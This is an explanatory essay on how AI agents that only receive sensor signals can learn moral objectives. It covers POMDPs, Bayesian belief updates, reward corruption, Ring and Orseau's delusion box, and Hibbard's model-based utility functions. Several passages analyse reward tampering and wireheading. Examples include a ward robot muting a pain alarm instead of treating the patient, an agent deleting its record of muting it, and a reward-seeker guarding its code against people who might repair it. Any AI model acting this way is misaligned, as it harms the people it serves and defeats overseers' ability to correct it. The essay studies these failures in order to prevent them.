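# Learning moral values when an AI receives only sensor signals

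## Signals, hidden states and objectives

Value learning is the study of how an AI system can acquire the objective that people intend it to have. It is part of AI alignment, the wider effort to build systems that do what people want. Most intended objectives concern the world, such as a patient without pain, a clean house or a fair decision. But an AI system receives only signals, meaning anything that arrives through its inputs, such as camera images, text, users' ratings or instrument readings. It must infer the condition of the world, which researchers call the hidden state, from these signals.

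*Environmental goals*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, gives a simple example of why the difference between a reward signal and the intended goal matters. Someone wants an agent (a system that takes actions) to put one apricot on a plate. The agent gets a video feed of the room, and a person presses a reward button whenever they see an apricot on the plate. As long as the person presses the button only for real apricots, learning to get the button pressed is the same as learning to supply apricots. The two differ once the agent can easily make fake apricots that fool the person, take control of the button, or change the wiring between the button and its own input. The problem is difficult because the reward signal looks the same in all these cases.

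### The loop of action and signal

The standard picture of such an agent comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, describes this as a loop. At each step the agent receives some indication of the current state and chooses an action. The action changes the state, and the agent receives a single number that scores the change. The agent should act to raise the long-run sum of these numbers.

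Most of the survey assumes that the agent perceives the exact state. Its example without that assumption is an agent that has to get from an office to a printer. Two places on the way look like "hall" but call for different moves. An agent that always takes the same action for a given view needs, on average, an infinite number of steps to arrive. Some randomness helps, and the best random rule that uses only the current view goes east about 60% of the time in any place that looks like a hall. In general, an agent needs memory of its past actions and signals, which together make up its history.

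The formal model for this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Operations researchers had studied it for decades before Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) presented it to an AI audience in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*. It has six parts, illustrated here with an imaginary robot on a hospital ward that should keep a patient free of pain but receives only an alarm.

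| Part | Symbol | Meaning | Ward robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | $S$ | Conditions the world can be in | The patient is in pain, or is not |
| Actions | $A$ | What the agent can do | Wait, or give a painkiller |
| Transitions | $T(s,a,s')$ | Probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ | How often a painkiller ends the pain, how often pain returns |
| Signals | $\Omega$ | What the agent can receive | Alarm, or silence |
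| Signal probabilities | $O(s',a,o)$ | Probability of signal $o$ after action $a$ has led to state $s'$ | The alarm sounds in 90% of pain cases and 20% of painless ones |
| Reward | $R(s,a)$ | Score for taking action $a$ in state $s$ | 1 for a step without pain, 0 for a step with pain |

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent's task is to maximize the expected discounted sum of its rewards, $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

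The last row of the table is ambiguous because "reward" can mean two things. In a POMDP, the reward function scores hidden states, and the robot does not have to receive the score. Kaelbling and colleagues treat this as a planning problem, in which the agent starts with a reward function and a complete and correct model of the world. In reinforcement learning, "reward" more often means a number the agent receives through an input, which makes it one more signal. Much of the disagreement over how to give machines moral objectives arises because designers have different meanings in mind.

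A utility function is broader than a reward function because it scores whole sequences of events instead of single steps. The discounted sum of rewards is one utility function. Another might give the highest score to any day on which the patient was never in pain for two consecutive hours, a preference that cannot be expressed by scoring each moment of pain separately.

### From an alarm to a belief

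Suppose that patients on this ward are in pain 30% of the time. Out of 1,000 checks, 300 then find a patient in pain, and the alarm sounds in 270 of those. The other 700 find no pain, and the alarm sounds in 140 of them anyway. So 410 checks come with an alarm, and in 270 of them the patient really is in pain. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is the same calculation in symbols:

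$$P(\text{pain}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{0.9\times 0.3}{0.9\times 0.3+0.2\times 0.7}=\frac{0.27}{0.41}\approx 0.66$$

After silence, the probability that something is wrong is $0.03/0.59$, or about 0.05. After an alarm, there is still roughly one chance in three that nothing is wrong. The robot's belief consists of these probabilities over hidden states, given the history so far.

In the full model the state can change between signals, so each update has two stages. The agent carries its old belief $b$ forward through the transition probabilities, then reweights every state by how probable the new signal is there:

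$$b'(s')=\frac{O(s',a,o)\sum_{s}T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{P(o\mid a,b)}$$

The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) notes that the new belief follows deterministically once the signal has arrived, so the signal is the only source of chance in the update.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with a row of four squares, three that look identical and one that is the goal. The agent starts out equally likely to be in any of the three plain squares, and a move succeeds nine times in ten. It tries to go east twice and sees a plain square each time, yet the probability it assigns to being in the easternmost square rises from 0.33 to 0.45 and then to 0.74. Although the signal stayed the same, the agent learned from its own moves and from not seeing the goal. Kaelbling and colleagues also note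 that a correctly computed belief contains everything in the history that is relevant to the present state, so the agent can forget the rest.

The robot can score its situation by averaging the reward over the possible states, weighted by its belief in each. With the table's numbers, a step after an alarm scores 0.34 and a step after silence scores 0.95. Kaelbling and colleagues concede that this looks strange, because the agent seems to collect reward "for merely believing that it is in good states". Their defence is that the belief comes from a correct model, so its probabilities are true. This defence is sound, but it depends on the model being correct. If the alarm sounds in only half of the pain cases, the chance of pain after silence is 21%, but a robot still using the old alarm rate puts it at 5%. The robot then scores the ward as better than it is, and the belief update itself does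 not reveal the mistake.

### Noise and influence

An agent can compensate for an alarm that sometimes errs by waiting for more signals. If a second alarm follows the first, the patient's condition has not changed and the two errors are independent, the probability of pain rises from 0.66 to 0.90. Kaelbling and colleagues show the same effect in the tiger problem. An agent faces two doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. Opening the prize door earns 10 points and opening the tiger's door loses 100, so a blind guess is worth −45 on average. The agent can instead give up 1 point to listen, and it hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. The best policy is to keep listening until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. If listening is right only 65% of the time, the difference has to reach five. With a less accurate sensor,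 the agent needs more observations, but it can still become nearly certain if it knows the error rates.

In the tiger problem, the agent can affect what it hears only by listening again, at a small penalty. Repeated observation stops helping when the agent can affect its signal in other ways. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. The paper distinguishes the true reward, which reflects what the designers wanted, from the observed reward, which the agent receives. A corruption function links the two and can differ from state to state. In the shower, it turns every true reward into a 1, so the average of a thousand readings is no closer to the true reward than a single reading. The observed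 reward is no longer an unbiased estimate of the true one. The paper's real example is a program trained on a boat-racing game, which learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets for a high score while losing every race.

Tampering is an action that changes a signal without changing the state the signal was meant to report. The shower robot does this unintentionally, by preferring the place where its sensor fails. An agent can also act on the sensor directly. A ward robot that mutes the alarm will hear silence whether or not the patient is in pain, so the silence carries no information about the patient. The extreme case is Ring and Orseau's delusion box, an imaginary device that lets an agent write its own inputs.

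*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes tampering with the program that computes the reward from tampering with the information that the program receives. It says that most learning agents at the time lacked the ability to tamper seriously, but it mentions a conjecture that social media algorithms shift their users' moods to collect more "likes". This would count as tampering if the conjecture is true and the algorithms' task is to serve useful content.

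Adding a second sensor to watch the first can help, within limits. Everitt and colleagues found that richer data can sometimes completely overcome systematic sensor errors if it doesn't all pass through one corruptible channel. According to Arbital, however, a sufficiently capable agent will eventually be able to interfere with the second sensor too. More readings correct for noise, and a separate channel can correct some corruption for as long as the agent can't interfere with it.

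### Two unknowns

The robot may be unsure what its objective should be, as well as what condition the patient is in. For example, the patient might accept some pain to have a clear head when their daughter visits in the afternoon. Even with an alarm that detected pain perfectly, the robot could still be unsure whether relieving the pain should take priority over keeping the patient clear-headed.

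Everitt and colleagues' diagrams use one hidden variable for how the world works and another for which reward function is right, and the agent sees neither. Their running example is a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds towards a goal area. In one version, the agent can see every square but has to learn whether its user wants the rocks or the diamonds.

A modeller can combine the second doubt with the first by counting the patient's preferences as part of the hidden state, so that a single belief covers both. The algebra then looks the same, but the two doubts still need different evidence. An alarm is evidence about pain, whereas evidence about preferences has to come from what people say and choose, or from an assumption that links other signals to what they want.

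What a robot can learn from a person also depends on what each of them can observe. On many wards, the nurse at the bedside can see the patient's face while the robot has only the alarm, so the robot can learn from her instructions about the patient's state as well as the objective. Elsewhere, the robot may watch all night while the nurse reads only a one-line summary in the morning, so she rates its work based on the summary alone. The robot and nurse may also both depend on the alarm. Modellers handle these cases by giving each party its own signals about one shared hidden state.

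### Reading an objective from choices

To learn an objective from people, an agent needs some account of how their choices relate to what they want. The common one is the Boltzmann model, in which people choose better options more often, though not always. If $r(c)$ is the reward of option $c$, the probability of choosing it is

$$P(c\mid r)=\frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c'}\exp(\beta\, r(c'))}$$

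where the sum runs over all the options and $\beta$ measures reliability. At $\beta=0$ the person picks at random; as $\beta$ grows, they almost always pick the best option.

Suppose the robot thinks two objectives are equally likely. Under "comfort", a full dose of painkiller is worth one unit more than a half dose, and under "clear head" it is worth one unit less. The patient takes the half dose. With $\beta=1$, the robot's probability that "clear head" is right rises from 0.5 to 0.73. With $\beta=3$, which assumes the patient chooses more reliably, it rises to 0.95.

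Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extended this reading to behaviour that does not look like an answer to a question. When someone switches a robot off, they have chosen that over letting it continue, so the robot can infer that the person probably prefers it stopping to what it was about to do. Demonstrations, physical corrections and spoken instructions can be read the same way, each as a choice from its own set of options. If the robot guesses that set wrongly, it can draw the wrong conclusion about what the person prefers, a risk that Jeon, Milli and Dragan acknowledge.

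*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) traces the model to work by Luce in 1959, and *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still calls it the standard model of human decision-making. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their outputs, usually comparisons of two answers. RLHF normally uses one value of $\beta$ for all the data, but the same paper proposes varying it with how reliable each judgement is likely to be.

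Doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, so choices alone cannot distinguish a careless person with strong preferences from a careful one with mild preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that estimating $\beta$ requires a calibration task for which the reward is already known. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that overestimating $\beta$ is more dangerous than underestimating it, because the robot then interprets mistakes as preferences.

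A deeper limitation is that this model always treats the best option as the most likely one, so it cannot represent a patient who regularly plays down pain and asks for less than they want. In the 2022 experiments, however, a Boltzmann model with a learned $\beta$ approximated many known systematic biases well enough to improve the inferred reward. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) still argues for richer models of how people fall short of their own aims, and that seems right when the errors are all in the same direction.

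### Three views of the objective

Researchers have proposed three ways to give an objective to an agent that receives only sensor signals. A signal-based objective scores the signals themselves, so the ward robot does well when the alarm is quiet or the reward number is high. A state-based objective scores hidden states as they appear in the agent's world model (its learned account of how states change and produce signals), so the robot does well when its model represents the patient as free of pain. A value learner starts without a settled objective and treats every signal, including a reward number or a patient's choice of dose, as evidence about which objective is right.

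## The view that the objective should be defined on the signals

The case for a signal-based objective starts from the fact that an agent can respond only to the signals it receives. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) defines an agent as a function that takes the history so far and returns the next action. If two worlds produce the same history, the agent does the same thing in both. A ward robot that has heard an hour of silence acts identically whether the patient is asleep or lying in pain next to a broken alarm. Since the robot learns about the patient only through the alarm, an objective about the patient seems unable to affect what the robot does.

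Someone who prefers a state-based objective can answer that the robot scores its beliefs about the patient. But the robot computes those beliefs from its history. If $b_h$ is its belief after history $h$, the belief-weighted average of rewards described earlier is

$$U(h)=\sum_s b_h(s)\,R(s)$$

For a given model, the result depends only on the history $h$, so any objective on hidden states that an agent can act on is also an objective on histories.

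That conclusion is right, but it gives signal-based objectives only limited support, because a history includes the agent's actions as well as its signals. On the ward described earlier, patients are in pain 30% of the time and the alarm stays silent in 59% of checks. A robot that earns a point for every silent check expects 0.59 points from waiting and 1 point from muting the alarm. A robot that uses $U$ expects 0.70 whether it waits or mutes the alarm, because muting does nothing for the patient. It also has a reason to leave the alarm on, because the alarm helps it decide when to give a painkiller. Both objectives are defined on histories, but only the first robot gains by muting the alarm, so the argument does not determine which function of history a designer should choose.

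Animals seem to offer a second argument. In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield point out that nothing in nature gives an animal a reward score, and that animals have no obvious input reserved for reward. The taste of an apple and the warmth of an embrace reach an animal through its ordinary senses, and it has to work out what they are worth. If people learn to care about each other from sensations alone, a machine might be able to do the same.

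Juechems and Summerfield's own explanation complicates this. They suggest that the brain holds desired levels of food, water, warmth and so on, and that an event is rewarding when it brings the animal closer to those levels. For an animal that lacks only water, the reward equals the amount it drinks, so in an experiment with a thirsty monkey the experimenter appears to supply the reward. They extend the idea to learned goals such as financial stability and moral worth. On this account, animals compute value from signals and never receive a ready-made reward number.

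Signals also have a practical advantage. A hospital can log every alarm and rating and check a robot's record against them, but nobody can log pain directly.

### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis in 2004 (Taha, *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*). The hypothesis is that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical signal that the agent receives.

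*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, gives examples of rewards. A robot learning to walk gets reward in proportion to its forward motion, and a robot in a maze loses a point for every step it takes before escaping. A robot that collects empty cans gets a point per can and might lose points when somebody yells at it. Sutton and Barto advise designers to reward a chess program only for winning. If they also reward it for taking pieces, it may learn to take pieces even when that loses the game.

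Silver, Sutton and colleagues made a different and bolder claim, that perception, language, social skill and the other abilities that make up intelligence could all arise from maximizing reward in a rich enough environment. Their main example was AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every step before the game ended. It discovered new opening sequences and learned to play safe when ahead, though no one rewarded it for either. They also imagined an agent that gets a point for every round pebble it collects. To do this well, it might have to understand tides, persuade people to help and build a corporation.

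The pebble example is a good argument that simple rewards can produce capable agents. It also implies that an agent's capability is no evidence that its reward was good, since a pebble collector could be highly intelligent and of no use to anybody. Silver and colleagues say only two things about the choice of goal: many goals can be expressed as rewards, and people can supply the reward themselves through thumbs-up buttons, surveys or spoken reactions. This would cover goals that people can recognize but can't define, which seem to include many moral goals.

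Critics responded quickly. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) called the claim "so vague as to be almost meaningless", because its proponents kept repeating that reward is enough instead of offering specific evidence. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) objects to representing reward as a single number. It disputes Silver and colleagues' view that methods with several separate objectives are solutions to special cases.

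Other researchers have studied which goals a reward can express. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) shows that some tasks in some environments have no suitable Markov reward, meaning one that depends only on the agent's latest step. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), Bowling, Martin and colleagues identify when the hypothesis holds. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories, including gambles over histories, and find that a Markov reward can represent the goal if and only if the preferences meet five conditions.

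Four of these are the standard conditions of expected utility theory:

- Completeness: for any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing the same third option into two gambles does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

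The fifth condition concerns time. Adding the same step $t$ to the front of two histories must multiply the difference in their value by a fixed factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1. When all five hold, the value of a history that begins with step $t$ and continues as $h$ is

$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where $r(t)$ is the reward for the step. A preference about consecutive hours, like the one in the earlier example, fails the fifth condition. Suppose the alarm should never sound two hours running. "Alarm, then silence" and "silence, then alarm" are equally good. With another alarm hour in front, however, the first contains two alarms in a row while the second still doesn't. A difference of zero has become a real difference, and no value of $\gamma(t)$ can produce that. An agent could still receive the right reward if whoever computes it remembers the previous hour. In general, though,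 a reward for preferences that meet only the first four conditions may depend on the entire history.

The standard conditions also exclude some moral views. Bowling and colleagues mention the virtues of justice and mercy, which some philosophers consider impossible to rank against each other. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise warns that a reward function can't represent goals that are incomparable or have no common measure. The continuity condition also rules out the preferences of a doctor who would rather leave a patient in mild pain than accept any risk of death, however small. These limits are serious, but they apply equally to scoring hidden states with a single number, so they don't count specifically against using signals.

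The more relevant part of Bowling and colleagues' analysis allows for a designer who observes more than the agent and sends it a reward based on those observations. For example, a nurse who can see the patient's face could send the ward robot a number as its reward. If her preferences meet the conditions, some sequence of rewards represents them. But the result assumes that the robot receives the numbers she sends.

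### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau dropped that assumption and described agents that can rewrite their own inputs. The agents are versions of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its history and chooses the action with the highest expected score. No computer could run such an agent, but it is useful for showing what behavior an objective produces when the agent's reasoning has no practical limits.

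The delusion box is any mechanism that lets the agent change signals from the world before it receives them. One part of every action affects the world, and the other is a program $d$ that the box runs on the incoming signal. If the world sends $o^e$, the agent receives $d(o^e)$. At the start, the box passes every signal through unchanged. Ring and Orseau compared four agents that differ only in how they score histories and how they weigh the future.

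The reward-seeking agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step as part of its signal. It can program the box to replace that reward with 1 every time. Whether it does so depends on how likely it thinks it is that the box exists. Call this probability $p$, and let $\bar r$ be its average reward when it doesn't use the box. Trying the box earns at least $p\times 1$ per step. Leaving the box alone earns at most $\bar r$ if the box exists and at most 1 if it doesn't. The agent will therefore use the box no later than when

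$$p>p\,\bar r+(1-p),\quad\text{that is,}\quad p>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

With an average honest reward of 0.5, the threshold is $1/1.5$, or about 0.67. With an average of 0.8, it is $1/1.2$, or about 0.83. A higher honest reward makes the agent wait for stronger evidence, but the threshold stays below 1 unless honest work receives the maximum reward.

The agent may switch below even these thresholds, because the calculation assumes that honest work would earn a perfect reward in a world without a box. Suppose instead that honest work earns an average reward of $\bar r$ whether or not the box exists, and that a failed attempt to use the box earns nothing. Then the agent switches once $p$ exceeds $\bar r$, which is 0.5 in the first example and 0.8 in the second. If the agent can try the box while it keeps working, a failed attempt loses no reward, so the agent will try if there is any chance that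 the box exists.

The goal-seeking agent scores 1 when its signals show that it has reached a goal, and its score halves with each step of delay. Suppose its goal is to receive video of an apricot on a plate, fetching one takes ten steps, and the box can produce the required images in three. By Ring and Orseau's formula, the agent will use the box by the time it thinks the probability that the box exists is above $2^{3-10}$, or 1 in 128. The threshold is this low because the box would save seven steps, and each step saved doubles the score.

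The prediction-seeking agent scores a point each time it correctly predicts its next signal. It makes few errors in a simple world and more in a complicated one. Once it believes it has a delusion box, it can program the box to send a sequence it already knows, such as an endless string of zeros. It then predicts perfectly and learns nothing more about the world.

The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can, so it looks for signals it can't predict. Signals it wrote itself can't help it work out which of the environments containing a box it is in, so it has to let the real signals through. It is therefore the only one of the four agents that doesn't use the box constantly.

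Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" with "arguments", which they say are less rigorous than theorems with proofs. Their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent covers a version that already knows its true environment, and they only expect the learning version to behave similarly. For the other three agents, they assume that the agent has explored enough to become as confident as necessary that the box exists. Still, the reasoning about reward is simple enough to check by hand, and I don't see how its conclusion could fail for a pure reward-seeker once the box is available and free to use.

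Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. This does not solve the problem of moral objectives, because a knowledge-seeking ward robot would study the patient's pain but have no reason to relieve it.

In the second half of their paper, the environment can also alter the agent's code, which makes the reward-seeker look more dangerous. In a simplified case, the agent either keeps its original code or becomes a "simpleton" that always sets its reward to 0. An agent with its original code can use the box to get a reward of 1 at every step, so its reward is 1 exactly when its code is intact. The best strategy for maximizing reward is then also the best strategy for survival. The box can leave the agent's other signals untouched, so the agent can still watch for threats, which might include the people who want to repair it.

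### Objectives over whole histories

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, argued that reinforcement learning can only produce agents whose goal is to maximize expected reward, and that this goal doesn't match human goals. One repair he considered is the observation-utility maximizer, which has no special reward input. Its designer writes a utility function $U$ that scores complete histories, and the agent picks the action with the highest expected score:

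$$a_t=\arg\max_a\sum_h P(h\mid h_t,a)\,U(h)$$

Here $h_t$ is the history so far, and the sum runs over all complete histories that could follow from it. Taking control of a reward button no longer helps the agent unless $U$ gives a high score to histories in which it does so. Because actions are part of the history, a designer can give a low score to any history in which the ward robot mutes the alarm and then hears silence.

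$U$ is difficult to write. Suppose the alarm shares a fuse with a lamp, and the robot learns that overloading the lamp's socket silences the alarm. A utility function that penalizes only pressing the mute button will score that silence as a success. To avoid this, the function would have to account for the ward's wiring and every other way the alarm could be silent without the patient being comfortable. This is one reason for model-based utility, which scores states in the agent's own model of the world.

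Defining utility over histories does not by itself prevent an agent from manipulating its own signals, because every possible agent fits that definition. Dewey shows this by taking any agent and assigning a utility of 1 to histories in which every action is the one that agent would have taken, and 0 to all others. The agent then counts as maximizing that utility, whatever it does. Ring and Orseau's four agents also have utility functions over histories, and three of them use the delusion box. Dewey went on to propose the value learner.

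### Securing the channel

Defenders of reward signals can reply that the delusion box violates the assumptions of the problem. According to *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, anything the agent can't change arbitrarily is part of its environment, and the computation of reward is always part of the environment because it defines the agent's task. On this view, an agent that can set its own reward has been badly engineered. The remedy is to run the reward program on a separate machine, restrict access to it and prevent the agent's actions from affecting the wiring.

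Defining the objective on the signals works well when designers know everything the agent's actions can affect. AlphaZero's moves change the position on a board, and no legal move changes how the program counts a win, so someone who wants a strong Go player has little reason to worry about a delusion box.

Everitt and colleagues' account of reward tampering helps show what the reply assumes in other cases. In their account, an agent has an instrumental goal, one it pursues as a means to reward, when it can cause an event and that event would raise its observed reward. Securing the channel stops the agent from causing the event, but the event would still raise its observed reward, so an agent that later finds a way in will have the same reason to use it. Everitt and colleagues therefore look for designs that remove this benefit, so that safety doesn't depend on how capable the agent is.

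Designers can also misjudge what an agent's actions can reach. Everitt and colleagues mention a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular sequences of moves. A program with access only to the game's controls could in principle use the bug to set its own score. They also describe an experiment in which researchers placed electrodes in the pleasure centres of rats' brains. The rats could press a button to stimulate themselves, and they soon pressed it so much that they forgot to eat and sleep. The electrodes had given them access to a channel that their skulls normally protect, without making them any cleverer.

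Training an agent on data collected beforehand offers some protection, since its actions during training can't affect rewards that already exist. Everitt and colleagues expect many of their results to apply in some form to this kind of training, but they leave the details to later work.

The channel is hardest to secure when a person is part of it. Silver and colleagues' kitchen robot receives a reward for cleanliness, which a human inspector might judge from time to time. They expect the robot to develop enough social intelligence to persuade young children to make less mess. A robot with that skill could also learn to influence the inspector, and locking the computer would not prevent this. The reward for moral objectives is likely to come from human judgement, so securing the channel means relying on the agent being unable to manipulate the people who judge it.

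## The view that the objective should be defined on modelled states of the world

When designers can't be sure of securing a signal, they can try to give the agent an objective that a false signal doesn't satisfy. People seem to have objectives of this kind. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, used his dogs as an example. He couldn't see them while he was writing, but he was confident they were in the kitchen and believed they were resting because he couldn't hear them. He cared about their happiness and used his mental model of the world to judge that they were reasonably happy. He would avoid any delusion that kept him from knowing how they were. A film on television also changes what he sees, but he uses it to update his model of a make-believe world rather than his model of the real one.

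In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) proposed designing AI agents along the same lines, in response to Ring and Orseau's delusion box. His agent first infers a model of its environment from its actions and signals, then scores the states in that model.

### Hibbard's two steps

For the first step, the agent looks for the most probable model $q$ given its history $h$:

$$q=\arg\max_{q'}\,P(h\mid q')\,\rho(q')$$

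Here $P(h\mid q')$ is the probability that model $q'$ would produce the signals in the history, given the agent's actions. The prior probability $\rho(q')$ halves with every extra bit in the model's length, so the agent favours shorter models. Suppose one model gives the history a probability of 2% and another, two bits longer, gives it 3%. The longer model makes the history one and a half times as likely, but its prior is only a quarter as large, so the agent chooses the shorter one.

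The second step gives the utility of the history:

$$U(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z)$$

Each $z$ is a sequence of hidden states consistent with the history. The agent multiplies the utility of each sequence by its probability and adds up the results. This extends the belief-weighted average of rewards described earlier from single states to whole sequences. The agent also has to learn its model, whereas Kaelbling and colleagues' planner starts with a correct one.

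The designer has to write $u_q$ before the model exists. This is easy in chess, because the designer knows the whole environment in advance and can write the objective in terms of it. If the designer knows nothing about the environment, a model-based objective is impossible. Hibbard puts the physical world between these cases. The designer can describe what to look for in words, pictures or sounds, and an algorithm matches the description to something in the learned model. His example is a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. Until the model is good enough, the agent follows a temporary objective that makes it explore. Hibbard acknowledges that the description may match nothing in the model, in which case the agent fails or keeps learning.

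$U(h)$ still depends only on the history, as any objective that an agent can act on must. But the agent fits its model to its actions as well as its signals, so it learns how its actions affect those signals. If the ward robot mutes the alarm, it can take the muting into account and work out that the silence that follows is weak evidence about the patient. Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking and goal-seeking agents score signals alone, so they don't correct for their own effect on them.

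### A hidden switch

One of Hibbard's two examples amounts to a hidden switch that is either on or off. The switch is set at random every fourth step and keeps its position in between. The agent receives a signal that shows the position, but it can overwrite the signal with any value it chooses. This overwriting mechanism is Hibbard's simplified delusion box. During training, the agent can discover that the switch is separate from the signal. If it overwrites the signal for a step or two and then stops, the signal returns to its earlier value, so something other than the signal must have stored that value.

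After training, the agent earns a point whenever its previous action matches the present position of the switch. It can predict the position on three steps out of four and has to guess on the fourth, so its average score is

$$\frac{1+1+1+0.5}{4}=0.875$$

If the agent keeps overwriting the signal, it loses track of the switch and has to guess at every prediction, so its average score falls to 0.5. It therefore leaves the signal alone. An agent that earned points for matching the signal would overwrite it, because it could write whatever signal matched its last action and score 1 every time.

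Hibbard admits that he argues by example and hasn't proved that any broad class of agents avoids self-delusion. Everitt and colleagues, in their work on reward tampering, also note that he covers only specific cases. The switch example favours his conclusion, because the agent earns points only by predicting the hidden state and so can't do well without information. Hibbard points out that this motive to observe can disappear in a world without chance, because an agent with an accurate model of such a world can predict everything without looking. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), he replied that our universe is fundamentally random, so no agent can learn to predict it perfectly. An agent can therefore usually learn something by observing, but the information may be too minor to affect its decisions.

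### The muted alarm

The ward robot is a harder test than the switch, because it has to change the hidden state as well as predict it. As before, 30% of patients are in pain, and the alarm sounds for 90% of those in pain and 20% of the others. Suppose that a treatment costs 0.1 points and ends the pain nine times out of ten, and that muting the alarm is free. One robot earns a point if the alarm is silent after it acts. Another earns a point if the patient is free of pain after it acts. Their expected scores are:

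| Action | Robot that scores silence | Robot that scores absence of pain |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Mute the alarm | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Treat the patient | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Mute and treat | 0.90 | 0.87 |

Treatment leaves 3% of patients in pain. The alarm then stays silent for 10% of these patients and 80% of the other 97%, so the probability of silence is 0.78 and the expected score is 0.68 after subtracting the cost of treatment. The robot that scores silence therefore mutes the alarm instead of treating the patient. For the robot that scores absence of pain, treatment has an expected score of $0.97-0.10=0.87$ and muting only 0.70, so it treats the patient.

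If this robot takes its own action into account, it learns nothing from the silence of an alarm it has muted, so its probability of pain stays at 0.30. If it updated on the silence alone, it would apply the alarm's usual error rates and put the probability at 0.05. It would then score muting at 0.95 and prefer it to treatment. Hibbard makes the same point about his agents, which couldn't account for having blinded themselves if actions had no role in the utility function.

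The second robot scores higher still if it listens for the alarm before deciding whether to treat. Treatment raises the expected score when the probability of pain is above $0.1/0.9$, or about 0.11, so the robot treats after an alarm, when the probability is 0.66, and waits after silence, when it is 0.05. It treats 41% of patients, which lowers the average score by 0.041, and leaves 5.7% of patients in pain, for a score of 0.90. If the alarm is muted from the start, the robot does best by treating everyone, which scores 0.87. Muting would therefore lower its score by about 0.03.

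That is a weak reason to protect the alarm, and a small change in the numbers removes it. If the penalty for treatment were only 0.04, treatment would be worthwhile even when the alarm was silent, so the robot would treat everyone and the alarm would have no value to it. If its objective gave even slight weight to saving electricity, it might switch the alarm off. A state-based objective removes the benefit of a false signal, but it gives the robot a reason to keep a true signal only when that signal could improve the outcome.

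### Present beliefs and future beliefs

A designer could still make a mistake by telling the robot to maximize its own future belief that the patient is free of pain. This objective looks safe as long as the robot updates its beliefs correctly. Before the robot listens, the probability it assigns to pain is 0.30. Afterwards, the probability is 0.66 in 41% of cases and 0.05 in the other 59%, which still averages 0.30. Because listening can't change the average, the robot can raise its expected belief that the patient is free of pain only by relieving pain.

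The objective fails if the robot can change how it forms beliefs. Suppose it can edit its model so that it rules out pain in patients on this ward. It would then expect to be certain later that all is well, which scores 1.00, compared with 0.87 for treatment. The robot could also mute the alarm and delete its record of having done so. It would later hear silence, apply the usual error rates and score 0.95. Kaelbling and colleagues' defence of scoring beliefs doesn't apply here, because it assumes the beliefs always come from a correct model.

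The solution is to score each plan with the model and objective that the agent has when it makes the plan. The robot's present model predicts that after the edit the patient will still have a 30% chance of being in pain, whatever the robot believes by then. The edit therefore scores 0.70, and the robot chooses treatment. In a notation adapted from Everitt and colleagues, an agent that plans at step $k$ can maximize either of two sums over later steps $t$:

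$$\text{Future scoring: }\sum_{t>k}R(b_t^{\,t};\theta_t)\qquad\qquad\text{Present scoring: }\sum_{t>k}R(b_t^{\,k};\theta_k)$$

Here $\theta_k$ is the agent's reward function at step $k$, and $b_t^{\,k}$ is the belief about step $t$ that its step-$k$ model would produce. The agent can raise its score by corrupting its later model or reward function under future scoring, but not under present scoring.

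Everitt and colleagues suggest that Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to propose present scoring for reward functions. He was designing Gödel machines in 2007, which are programs that can rewrite any part of their own code. In his 2015 book, Hibbard writes the idea as a utility function with two arguments, $U(h_m,h)$. The agent learns its model from the history so far, $h_m$, and uses that model to score a possible longer history $h$.

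People can reason in the same way about changes to their own motives. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, explained that he avoids becoming a methamphetamine addict because his model of the world predicts that he would then stop valuing his health and his wife. He values both now, so he counts that future as bad even though his future self might not.

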